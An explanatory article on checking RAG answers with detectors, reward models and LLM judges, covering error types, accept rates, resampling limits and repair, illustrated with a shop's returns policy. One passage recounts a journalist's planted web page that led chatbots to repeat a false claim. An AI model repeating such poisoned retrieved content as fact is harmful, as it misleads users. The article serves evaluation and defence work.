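# Checking answers in retrieval-augmented generation: how to choose reward models, LLM judges and grading rubrics

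## What a verifier in a RAG system has to decide

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model uses them to write an answer. Companies use it when the answer depends on material the model didn't learn in training, such as internal files, case law, clinical guidelines or last month's returns policy. The documents help a great deal, but the answer can still be bad because the search can miss the right document and the model can misread, embellish or overlook the one it receives. A verifier is a component that checks the answer before anyone relies on it and returns either a verdict (pass or reject) or a score.

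"Is this answer right?" sounds like one question. It is really several. Take a shop whose customer asks the chatbot how long they have to return headphones they have already opened. The search brings back two passages of the shop's policy. Under one, the shop refunds unopened goods within 30 days. Under the other, it exchanges opened audio products within 14 days but does not refund them. The chatbot might give any of these answers:

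| Label | Answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | "You have 30 days to return them for a refund." | The 30 days cover unopened goods only |
| Complete | "We can't refund opened headphones, but you can exchange them within 14 days." | None |
| Incomplete | "You have 14 days." | Leaves out that the customer gets an exchange and no money |
| Wrong abstention | "Our policy doesn't cover opened headphones." | It does |

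The shop would be happy to send the complete answer. The other answers fail for different reasons, and a check that catches one can easily miss the others.

### Where answers go wrong

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those companies run and classified its errors. Software first cuts the documents into short passages, called chunks, and stores a numerical representation of each. For a new question, a retriever picks the chunks whose representations are closest to the question's. A second model, the reranker, reads those chunks alongside the question and orders them by relevance. The top few chunks become the context, which both the language model that writes the answer and the verifier use.

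Sometimes the evidence never reaches the model. One of the test questions was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer said "the country" without naming it, so the retriever ranked it low and the model gave a vague answer from what it had. The retriever could miss the shop's 14-day rule in the same way if chunking separated the rule from its heading, "Opened audio products".

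Errors often begin before the model writes the answer. The pipeline got 832 of 3,108 English questions on finance, law and medicine wrong, and an automatic classifier traced 239 of those errors to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to the answering model. The exact split is unreliable because the classifier agreed with human annotators on the stage only 57.8% of the time. However, the annotators attributed even fewer errors to the answering model, just 93 of the 377 they labelled. By these two counts, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the errors began at an earlier stage.

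If the 14-day passage is missing from the context, a verifier can't fix the problem by reading the answer more carefully. The best the chatbot can do is abstain, meaning it replies that the context does not contain the answer. A verifier that passes this abstention is correct, even though the customer's question goes unanswered.

Better search doesn't remove the need for a verifier either. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions whose answers need facts from several documents. Of the baseline system's 551 wrong answers, 382 lacked a required passage. When the system kept a running list of the sub-questions it had yet to answer, with the same retriever and documents, the number of wrong answers lacking a passage fell to 234, but the total fell only to 533. The system more often answered wrongly despite having all the evidence, declared a sub-question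 settled too early, or gave up. Part of that shift arises because the list reveals premature decisions that were hidden among the baseline's errors. Still, as search improves, a larger share of the remaining errors is left for the verifier to catch.

Retrieved evidence can also fail to change the answer. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models stuck to incorrect information from training even when the correct evidence was in the context. Perhaps more often, the model uses the evidence but misinterprets it. Leung and colleagues found that misinterpretation was the largest class of answer-writing error, at 178 of the 832. In one case, asked what sentences two defendants had received, the model gave one defendant's sentence and the other's right to appeal within 30 days. The contradicted headphones answer is also a misinterpretation,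 because the 30 days in the context apply to different goods.

The model may also add claims of its own. When asked for a patient's medical history, Leung and colleagues' pipeline reported Parkinson's disease with tremors, although the patient's record showed generally good health before the present illness. Outright fabrication of this kind was rarer than its reputation suggests, with 34 cases out of 832, so a verifier built only to catch it would have found little in that data.

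A model can answer when it should abstain, or abstain when it should answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) found that the larger models of the time did well when the context held the answer, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it didn't. Smaller models hallucinated or abstained even when the context was sufficient. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran a more controlled test, giving each model the same question twice, once with a context that held the answer and once with the key fact replaced, removed or blurred. Most of the 39 open-weight models strongly favoured answering. Qwen3.6-27B, with its reasoning mode on, answered 57% of the questions it should have declined and declined only 2% of those it should have answered. A few models favoured abstaining. Olmo-3-7B did so most strongly, answering 12% of the questions it should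 have declined and declining 48% of those it should have answered.

*CLADE* (2026) describes how a passage that is accurate and points in the right direction, but lacks the needed detail, can be enough to stop a model from abstaining when it should. The shop's 30-day rule is such a passage. If the chatbot retrieves only that rule, it has text about the shop, returns and a time period, but not the fact it needs to answer the question.

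Reducing one kind of abstention error tends to increase the other. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports a prompt change meant to stop the model from deflecting questions. After the change, the number of answers that an automatic checker failed for refusing fell from 27 to 7, but the number it failed for unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55. Counting only refusals would have missed that increase.

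Finally, an answer can leave out something essential even when everything it says is correct. Leung and colleagues describe a case where the question asked for the sentences of two defendants and the response correctly gave only one. "You have 14 days" fails in the same way, but it is worse because the customer can't notice the gap until they get to the counter.

### Grounded and true

An answer is grounded (or faithful) when the context supports all of its factual claims, even if the context itself is wrong. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) instructs human raters to ignore whether the source document is correct or trustworthy, which it leaves to a separate task. Raters must also ignore whether the response is relevant to the query.

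A retrieved document can itself be wrong. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) recounts how the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on a personal website that ranked Germain first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the claim to users. Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes* (2026), a reprint of part of the BBC article, adds that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, and that the chatbots seemed to give the page more weight after Germain added the words "this is not satire". A verifier comparing the false answers with the retrieved page would have passed them because they matched it.

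A more ordinary and much more likely problem for the shop is an outdated help page. Suppose the shop cut its exchange period from 14 days to 7 and nobody updated the page. The answer "You can exchange them within 14 days" is then grounded in the page but false. The fix is to correct the page. Improving the verifier wouldn't help, because nothing in the context reveals the error. Leung and colleagues left faults in the documents out of their list of error types, so their counts don't show how often this happens.

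An answer can also be true but ungrounded. Zhang and colleagues found that every model they tested sometimes gave the correct answer from memory when the context lacked it. A verifier that has only the context can reasonably fail such an answer, because it can't tell whether the remembered information is still correct. For example, a chatbot that recalls a shop's policy from two years ago sounds the same as one that recalls the current policy.

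### Detectors, reward models and LLM judges

A detector is a small model trained to mark unsupported claims, sentences or words. It takes the context and a piece of the answer, and typically returns a probability that the context supports that piece. For "You have 30 days to return them for a refund", that probability should be low. Detectors take little compute to run on every answer, but they check only for support, not relevance. A remark about the shop's unopened speakers would pass if the context supported it, even though the customer asked about something else.

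A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one marked better and one worse, and gives any new answer a single score, where higher means better. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) test a reward model in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, counting a prediction as correct when the better answer in a pair gets the higher score. This kind of scoring suits a system that writes several answers and picks the best. It suits a pass-or-reject decision less well, because a score of 2.3 can't be read as a pass or a fail until someone has used labelled answers to set a threshold. The model also learns what counts as better only from its training pairs, and Franzone and colleagues point out that most such pairs reward general helpfulness and fluency. A model trained on them may give a low score to an honest "the policy doesn't cover this".

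An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to grade an answer, usually against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad*, for example, describes a judge that reads a source and a statement and rates from 0 to 3 how well the source supports the statement. An LLM judge is the easiest of the three kinds of verifier to adapt to new criteria. A shop that wants to start checking exchange terms can add a line to the prompt, whereas a detector or reward model would need new training data. However, every grade requires a call to a large model, and the verdicts can change with the prompt's wording.

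### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Any verifier that passes or rejects can mistakenly reject a good answer or pass a bad one. Suppose people grade 100 chatbot answers and find 80 acceptable, and a verifier then grades the same 100.

| | Verifier passes | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: acceptable | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| People: unacceptable | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

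The true-accept rate is the share of acceptable answers that the verifier passes, here 68 of 80, or 85%. The false-accept rate is the share of unacceptable answers that it passes, here 6 of 20, or 30%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the terms true and false positive rates for these, and *Give Up to Get More* (2026) uses true and false acceptance rates.

It takes both numbers to describe a verifier, because one that passes everything has a perfect true-accept rate and is useless. Snowflake's groundedness judge initially leaned toward accepting too much. On a large set of labelled statements, it passed 2,504 that were labelled unsupported and rejected 561 that were labelled supported. After Snowflake revised the prompt, including adding a warning against false positives, false accepts fell to 1,088 and false rejects rose to 624. That is a big improvement if a false accept is about as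 harmful as a false reject, and a bigger one if it is more harmful.

In the table, 68 of the 74 answers the shop sends out are acceptable, or 92%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls this share the verifier's precision. It depends on the answering model as much as on the verifier, so the shop can't calculate it from the two accept rates alone. If half of the chatbot's answers were unacceptable instead of a fifth, and the accept rates stayed the same, only about 74% of the answers sent out would be acceptable.

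Plain agreement is a poor summary, and the table shows why. The verifier and the people agree on 68 + 14 = 82 answers out of 100. A verifier that passes everything would agree with them on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The human graders accept 80% of answers and the verifier accepts 74%, so by chance both would accept 0.80 × 0.74 = 59.2% of the time and both would reject 0.20 × 0.26 = 5.2% of the time, for a total of 64.4%. Observed agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.49. For the verifier that passes everything, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0. A kappa of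 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means the graders agree less often than they would by chance.

### The order of the checks

All of this assumes that someone has decided what "acceptable" means. A popular approach is to score several qualities separately. Snowflake's "RAG triad" scores whether the context is relevant to the question, whether the answer is grounded in the context, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. Separate scores help with finding which part of a system is broken, but they are much less useful for choosing between two answers.

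Suppose the chatbot writes "You can exchange them within 14 days, not refund them, and we'll email you a prepaid label," but it invented the label. This answer might score 3 out of 3 for relevance and 2 for groundedness, while "You have 14 days" might score 2 for relevance and 3 for groundedness. The totals are tied, and if the scores are weighted, the choice of weights decides which answer wins. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem of an answer that is more relevant but less faithful than another.

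Snowflake's relevance prompt has the judge score "I don't know" and refusals as 0. A chatbot that correctly abstains because the context lacks the answer therefore gets the same score as one that abstains when the answer is there. The context-relevance score might help tell these cases apart, but only if somebody writes a rule for combining the two scores.

Xu and colleagues propose a fixed order instead, which they used to build ContextualJudgeBench, a test for judges with 2,000 answer pairs. The first check is whether the context called for answering or abstaining. If both responses are real attempts to answer, the more grounded one wins. If they are equally grounded, the more complete one wins, and if they are equally complete, the more concise one wins. An advantage on a later check never makes up for a loss on an earlier one, so nobody needs to pick weights. Under this order, "You have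 14 days" beats the answer with the imaginary label.

Abstention comes first because a checker looking for unsupported terms may miss a wrong abstention. "Our policy doesn't cover opened headphones", for example, contains no return period and no promise of a refund. To catch the error, the verifier has to read the context against the customer's question and decide whether the context held an answer. The groundedness check then removes the 30-day refund, and the completeness check ranks "You have 14 days" below the complete answer. Conciseness matters only between good answers. A reply that gave the exchange rule in full and then recited the policy on unopened goods would lose to a reply that gave only the rule.

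But this order can produce a ranking that few shops would want. Both policy passages are in the context, so answering was right and abstaining was wrong. Read literally, the first check therefore ranks the false promise of a 30-day refund above the wrong abstention. Xu and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it pairs refusals with good answers where the context has the answer. A live system will have the problem whenever every candidate answer is bad. The simplest fix is to treat the first three checks as gates, reject any answer that fails one, and rank only the rest. The order of the gates then affects only how much checking the verifier does and what reason it gives for a rejection, not which answers pass.

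"Equally grounded" also needs a definition. If one answer has a single trivial unsupported phrase and the other omits half of what the customer needs, a strict reading of the order ranks the second higher. Franzone and colleagues, who adapted the order to legal questions, apply it less strictly. They use four labels (fully supported, partially supported, unsupported and contradicted) and choose among them mainly by the answer's main conclusion. An unsupported main conclusion makes the whole answer unsupported, while an unsupported side remark makes it only partially supported.

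Their legal version drops conciseness from the list, since it is often a matter of taste in legal answers. It adds correctness between groundedness and completeness, because an answer can be based on the retrieved passages and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. The passages may give a general rule when the case is an exception, or they may leave out the statute that overrides them. The same problem could arise in the shop example. If consumer law gave online buyers a right to a refund that the shop's policy fails to mention, "We can't refund opened headphones" would be grounded, complete and wrong. Franzone and colleagues could check correctness because each of their questions came with a reference answer. A chatbot facing a new question has none, so a live check needs some other source of truth, such as a lawyer or a maintained set of rules. When the context isn't enough to answer the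 question, they apply only the first check and rank abstaining above any attempt to answer.

### What the operator has to choose

Some of these verdicts are matters of fact, such as whether the policy passages give a period for opened headphones and whether 30 days applies to them. Two careful readers should agree on these, and if they don't, one of them has probably misread something or the policy is badly written.

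Xu and colleagues acknowledge that how to evaluate an answer often depends on what the practitioner cares about. The operator decides how much worse a false accept is than a false reject. For a shop, false accepts are becoming more expensive. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for chatbot answers that sound like policy but aren't. A shop that may have to honour a refund its chatbot invented should tolerate many needless abstentions to avoid that. A clinic has a harder choice. A midwife may be worse off with no answer than with a sound answer that contains an unsupported detail, but if that detail is the dose, the answer may be much worse than none.

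The operator also decides whether a true claim from outside the context counts as a fault, whether length matters, whether to pay for a correctness check, and what a complete answer must contain. For example, the customer asked how long, and "You have 14 days" answers that. The shop may require any answer about returning opened goods to make clear that there is no refund, or it may leave the customer to ask. Either policy is defensible, but unless the shop writes its choice down, graders will each decide for themselves.

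## What to do with a rejected answer, and how much filtering can gain

The verifier in the earlier table rejected 26 of the chatbot's 100 answers, and 12 of those were good. When an answer is rejected, the shop can say it doesn't know, have the model write another, search the documents again, repair the faulty part, or hand the question to a member of staff. Whichever it chooses will also apply to the 12 good answers. The options differ in how long the customer waits, how many good answers the shop loses and how many bad ones still reach customers. None of them catches the 6 bad answers that the verifier passed.

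The best choice also depends on why the answer failed. If the 14-day rule never reached the model, only a new search can supply it. If the model had the rule but the answer misstated it, a second attempt may succeed. If the answer invented a prepaid label, deleting that claim is enough. It helps if the verdict includes which check failed, because a bare "reject" doesn't tell the shop which of these problems to fix.

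### Withholding the answer

Withholding rejected answers adds no delay beyond the check itself, but it loses the good answers that the check wrongly rejects. Judging it requires two numbers: coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random also lowers the hallucination rate. If the shop withheld half its answers at random, it would send out about 10 bad answers per 100 questions instead of 20, but about one in five of the answers it sent would still be bad.

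Withholding answers based on a good signal works much better than withholding them at random. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tests a critic on questions with deliberately misleading evidence. The critic estimates how risky it is to answer from the retrieved evidence. Answering everything gave 52.6% accuracy. Withholding the least confident 20% raised accuracy on the rest to 62.0%, and withholding half raised it to 78.0%. Per 100 questions, the first 20 withheld answers therefore included about 17 wrong ones and 3 right ones, while the next 30 included about 19 wrong and 11 right, so withholding more answers meant losing more right answers for each additional error avoided.

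*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) reports a similarly good trade-off when filtering is mild. With Qwen-2.5-7B, raising the threshold for answering from 0.05 to 0.30 cut wrong answers from about 26 to 14 per 100 questions, while right answers fell only from 59 to 56.

Withholding answers can lower accuracy if the signal used to select them is bad. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) found that the score a retriever gives its best document barely predicted whether the answer would be correct. In the most striking case, answering only the 10% of questions with the highest scores gave 39.1% accuracy, 26 points lower than answering every question.

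### Sampling again

The system can also have the model write another answer from the same context, check that one, and continue until an answer passes or it has made N attempts. Srinivasan Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives an exact formula for how often this works. Let p be the share of the model's samples that are acceptable, t the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate. Then:

- a = tp is the chance that a sample is acceptable and passes.
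- s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that a sample passes at all.

The first attempt delivers an acceptable answer with probability a. The second attempt happens only if the verifier rejects the first, which has probability 1 − s, so it adds (1 − s)a. The third adds (1 − s)²a, and so on. The sum over N attempts is

chance of delivering an acceptable answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor, the chance that at least one attempt passes, approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, is the verifier's precision. It doesn't depend on N, so more attempts can't raise the result above this limit, called the precision ceiling.

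Suppose the shop's verifier is slightly better than before, with t = 0.9 and f still 0.3. The table gives rounded outcomes per 100 easy questions (p = 0.8) and per 100 hard ones (p = 0.3).

| p | f | Attempts allowed | Acceptable | Bad | Withheld | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 72 | 6 | 22 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 3 | 91 | 8 | 1 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 27 | 21 | 52 | 56% |
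| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 48 | 38 | 14 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 57 | 15 | 29 | 79% |

This works very well on the easy questions. Without a verifier, the shop would send 80 acceptable answers and 20 bad ones. With a verifier and up to three attempts, it sends 91 acceptable answers and 8 bad ones. Most first attempts pass, so the model writes only about 1.3 answers per question on average. On the hard questions, three attempts still leave 38 bad answers, and more attempts would mostly turn the 14 withheld answers into a nearly even mix of good and bad ones.

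Among passing answers, the odds of an acceptable one are p/(1 − p) × t/f, so this verifier multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3. The odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1 on easy questions, but only from 3:7 to 9:7 on hard ones. Cutting f to 0.1 makes the multiplier 9, which raises the ceiling from 92% to 97% on easy questions and from 56% to 79% on hard ones. Raising t to 1 instead would lift the ceiling on hard questions only to 59%. False acceptances therefore matter most on hard questions, while the true-accept rate mainly determines how many attempts the system needs.

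When there is only one attempt, though, a low true-accept rate substantially lowers the success rate. Iyengar applied the formula to an AI agent's fixes for software bugs, with a language model as the verifier. Filtering a single fix at a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of bugs solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes. This measure counts withheld fixes and wrong fixes equally as failures, so a team for which a wrong fix is worse than no fix might still want the filter.

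### When more samples stop helping

The formula assumes that the samples for a question are independent, each with the same chance of being acceptable and the same chance of being wrongly accepted by the verifier. It holds for each question separately, but using an average p across questions overstates the gain if some questions are much harder than others.

Suppose p is 0.95 for 80% of the shop's questions and 0.2 for the rest. The average is still 0.8, and one attempt still gives 72 acceptable answers and 6 bad ones. But three attempts give about 85 acceptable, 11 bad and 4 withheld, instead of 91, 8 and 1. Most easy questions pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go disproportionately to the hard ones. As a result, about a quarter of the answers that pass on the second or third attempt are bad, compared with 8% of those that pass on the first.

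This limit on resampling goes back to *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a more thorough set of tests on the programs that passed. Some of those programs were wrong, which limited accuracy however many attempts were allowed. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. They then gave each correct program one point and subtracted four for each wrong one. For the four models whose curves they highlight, the best number of attempts was at most five. With a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning the model was better off not trying. If all tasks were equally hard, every attempt would have the same balance of likely gain and loss, so more attempts would either always help or never help. The best number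 can fall in between because the tasks left after the first attempts are the harder ones, where that balance is worse.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Mining or Synthesis?*, where human experts rechecked mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had passed. Of the answers that passed on the model's second attempt, 28% were wrong. The share rose to 35% for answers that took three or four attempts and 49% for those that took five to eight. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated only 12.6% of this last group as wrong, so it missed most of the errors.

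Uneven difficulty also limits how often a correct answer turns up. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Far more attempts raise this to 98%, but the accuracy of choosing the most common answer stays near 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that most applications can't close this gap, because few have a verifier that rejects every wrong answer.

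This evidence comes mostly from mathematics and code. Another reason to expect less from resampling in RAG is that every sample uses the same context. If the 14-day rule is missing from it, a model that rarely abstains will keep giving wrong periods until one passes. Samples can also be near-copies. If the model misreads the 30-day rule in the same way three times, the verifier will probably reach the same verdict each time, so three attempts help little more than one. Iyengar leaves near-copies out of the formula and warns that they may bias it.

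Drafts written from different subsets of the retrieved passages should be less alike. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes Speculative RAG, a system that writes drafts this way and has a verifier choose the best one, which adds delay. Two or three attempts is a sensible limit until a shop has measured its own chatbot, because most of the gain under the formula comes from those attempts and the risk grows with further ones.

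### Sending the highest-scoring sample

The system can also write N answers, score them all, for instance with a reward model, and send the one with the highest score, instead of stopping at the first answer that passes. It then has to write all N answers even when the first was fine. This method always sends an answer, so the shop also needs a minimum score if it wants to be able to withhold one.

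The ceiling also changes, because as N grows the best-scored answer comes from the very top of the score range, and the share of acceptable answers there sets the limit. Suppose 80 of every 100 samples are acceptable, but the top score band contains 8 acceptable samples and 4 bad ones, and scores below that band don't separate good from bad. A single sample is acceptable 80% of the time, but the best-scored of ten is acceptable only about 71% of the time, and this falls towards 67% with more samples. The false answer "You have 30 days to return them for a refund" can quite easily earn a top score because it is short, direct and close to the wording of the policy.

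The best method depends on the task. Iyengar tested a score that combines many judges and reward models, taken from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025). On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top-scored answer was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when choosing among answers that LLM judges had passed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the top-scored answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using a single judge call per answer.

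No way of choosing helps if every candidate is wrong. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, drew 16 answers to each of thousands of questions about medical images. Depending on the question set, none of the 16 was correct for 18% to 39% of the questions. Their method focuses its checks on individual claims that the leading candidates disagree about. This would also suit the shop. If two drafts promise an exchange and a third promises a refund, checking that one point against the policy settles more than rescoring each whole answer.

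### Retrieving again

A new search takes time. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) measured median response times of 7 to 12 seconds for three RAG products, compared with 3 seconds for a model answering without retrieval. The delay is easiest to justify when a question needs facts from several documents. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) turns the question into a checklist of facts, compares the retrieved passages with it, and searches again for whatever is missing. Going from one round to three raised the F1 score (overlap with the reference answer) from 0.398 to 0.447 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia pages.

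But extra searching can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models questions about Minecraft, 300 of which concerned features newer than the wiki pages the models could search. On those 300, the models correctly said they lacked the answer 56.4% of the time after one search, but only 46.4% of the time when they could request up to two more. Accuracy on the 700 answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

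The small gain makes sense because the first search had already found the needed passage for 91% of the answerable questions. The loss probably comes from passages that look relevant but don't answer the question. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched further, found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. The same could happen at the shop if a customer asked about opened speakers and a wider search found only the rule for opened headphones.

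In these tests, the answering model decided when to search again. Searching again only after a verifier rejects an answer might do less harm, though Thakur and colleagues didn't test that. The verifier would also need to decide when to stop, and *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) notes that accepting one wrong answer early prevents any better answer that later rounds would have produced.

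Two precautions seem worth taking. The system should base the new query on the customer's question and the list of missing facts, not on the rejected draft. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that plan their own searches, an invented claim in a draft can steer the next search and be reinforced by the results. The system should also keep a correct abstention unless the new passages contain the missing fact. A stricter passage filter can help preserve correct abstentions. However, according to *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, dropping every passage that an LLM judge doesn't consider supportive makes answers more faithful but can leave the model with too little evidence for questions that need several documents.

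### Repairing the answer

Repair changes the faulty part of an answer and keeps the rest. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three repair methods using RAGTruth, a collection of RAG outputs in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers in RAGTruth, and software split those 916 into 7,926 claims. A language model then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and the 3,014 claims with a probability below 50% went to repair.

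One method deleted every such claim. Another tried to replace the claim with a matching piece of the source, and deleted it if that failed. The third had a model rewrite the claim. If that failed, it tried source text, then deletion. For example, one claim gave an arrest date and a possible 15-year prison term, but the source supported only the prison term. Deletion lost both facts, whereas rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Three LLM judges then checked the results for unsupported content.

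| | Text kept | Faulty, by Qwen | Faulty, by Llama | Faulty, by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Deleted | 64% | 54% | 65% | 95% |
| Replaced with source text | 75% | 62% | 69% | 96% |
| Rewritten | 80% | 65% | 71% | 98% |

The design nearly guarantees the order of the rows, because the other two methods only put back text that deletion would have removed, so the sizes of the differences are more informative. Rewriting kept 16 percentage points more of the text than deletion did, but the share of faulty answers was also higher, by 11 points according to Qwen and 5 points according to Llama. After deletion, Qwen and Llama still judged more than half of the answers faulty.

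Those percentages are unreliable because the judges agreed poorly with the human annotations. On the unchanged answers, Cohen's kappa was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, which marked nearly everything as faulty. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were useful, and "text kept" includes some poor substitutions, such as a complaint about a restaurant's menu that replaced a claim about its ambience.

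The pipeline also edited answers that needed no repair. Human annotators had found nothing wrong with 176 of the 916 flagged answers, yet the pipeline edited 83.5% of them. Among the claims sent to repair that could be matched to the human annotations, only 40% overlapped a passage the annotators had marked. When a verifier raises this many false alarms, deleting flagged claims removes a lot of good text. Rewriting them does less damage, because a supported claim may keep its meaning after a needless rewrite.

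A stricter filter can make deleting claims look better than it is. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) score each claim by how well it matches a relevant document and delete claims that score below a threshold. They set the threshold using labelled answers, aiming for a chosen share of answers with no unsupported claims left. Across six pairings of model and question set, filtering with a 90% target raised that share from 56–76% to 89–91%, but it kept only 20–60% of the claims and left 22–68% of the answers empty.

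An empty answer contains nothing unsupported, so it counts as a success. With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers with any text left from 65% to 10%. Among answers that still had text, the share that was fully supported rose only from 70% to 72%. The filter did better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where that share rose from 81% to 95% and 48% of answers kept some text. These figures are rough because each set had only 60 questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also finds that empty and vague answers can inflate such scores, and that the filters perform poorly when live questions differ from the labelled ones or the context contains distracting passages.

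Deletion can't complete an incomplete answer either. The model has to revise the whole text with feedback on what it left out. In *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026), precision fell at the first revision, two revisions improved coverage of the needed points, and a third undid that improvement. Each revision requires another full generation. For the shop, deletion suits an invented extra such as the prepaid label, and a single revision suits the incomplete answer "You have 14 days". The false promise of a 30-day refund has nothing worth keeping, so the system should generate a new answer.

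### Handing the question to a person

A staff member can look up what the documents lack and recognise good answers that the verifier rejected. This takes staff time, and the user may wait hours for an answer. The number of questions that reach staff depends on what the system tries first.

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, staff review 22 of every 100 easy questions if every first rejection goes to them. If staff always supply an acceptable answer, customers receive 94 acceptable answers and 6 bad ones. A shop would do much better to allow three attempts before the handover, which cuts the reviews to about 1 and raises the bad answers only to 8.

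On the hard questions, the same change cuts reviews from 52 to 14 per 100 but raises bad answers from 21 to 38. Each extra attempt gives the verifier another chance to pass a bad answer, and staff never see a question once an answer to it passes. If the shop can recognise hard questions in advance, for instance by topics such as warranties or unusual products, it should send them to staff after the first rejection and resample only for the easy ones.

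## Choosing a small model that checks support in the documents

All of these options work better when the verifier passes fewer bad answers. A detector is the verifier that takes the least compute to run on every answer.

### From pieces of an answer to a verdict

A detector checks a whole answer by splitting it into sentences, claims or words and scoring each piece against the context. A rule then combines the scores into one verdict.

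Suppose the chatbot writes, "You can exchange opened headphones within 14 days. We'll email you a prepaid label." The detector might score the first sentence 0.96 and the second, which is invented, 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, the second sentence fails, and one false promise is enough to reject the answer. If you averaged the scores instead, the answer would get 0.52 and pass, even though it promises a label the documents don't mention.

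Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, found that judging each answer by its worst sentence instead of the average of its sentences raised AUROC from 0.736 to 0.814. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The drawback is that false alarms add up across sentences. If a detector has a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each supported sentence, independently of the others, it will reject about 26% of sound ten-sentence answers.

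Splitting can also change what the answer says. Here a careless splitter drops the word "opened":

| Answer | Claims after splitting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "You can exchange opened headphones within 14 days, but you can't return them for a refund." (correct) | "You can exchange opened headphones within 14 days." "You can't return headphones for a refund." | Rejected, because the 30-day rule contradicts the second claim |
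| "You can return opened headphones for a refund within 30 days." (false) | "You can return headphones for a refund." "The refund period is 30 days." | Passed, because the 30-day rule supports both claims |

The missing condition may also be in the customer's question. In "You have 30 days to return them for a refund", only the question shows that "them" means opened headphones. If the detector doesn't read the question, software should rewrite the sentence to include the condition before the detector checks it.

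*The Warrant Gap* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring the evidence it finds for each part against the full original claim. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the splitter keep negations, quantities, times and words such as "may".

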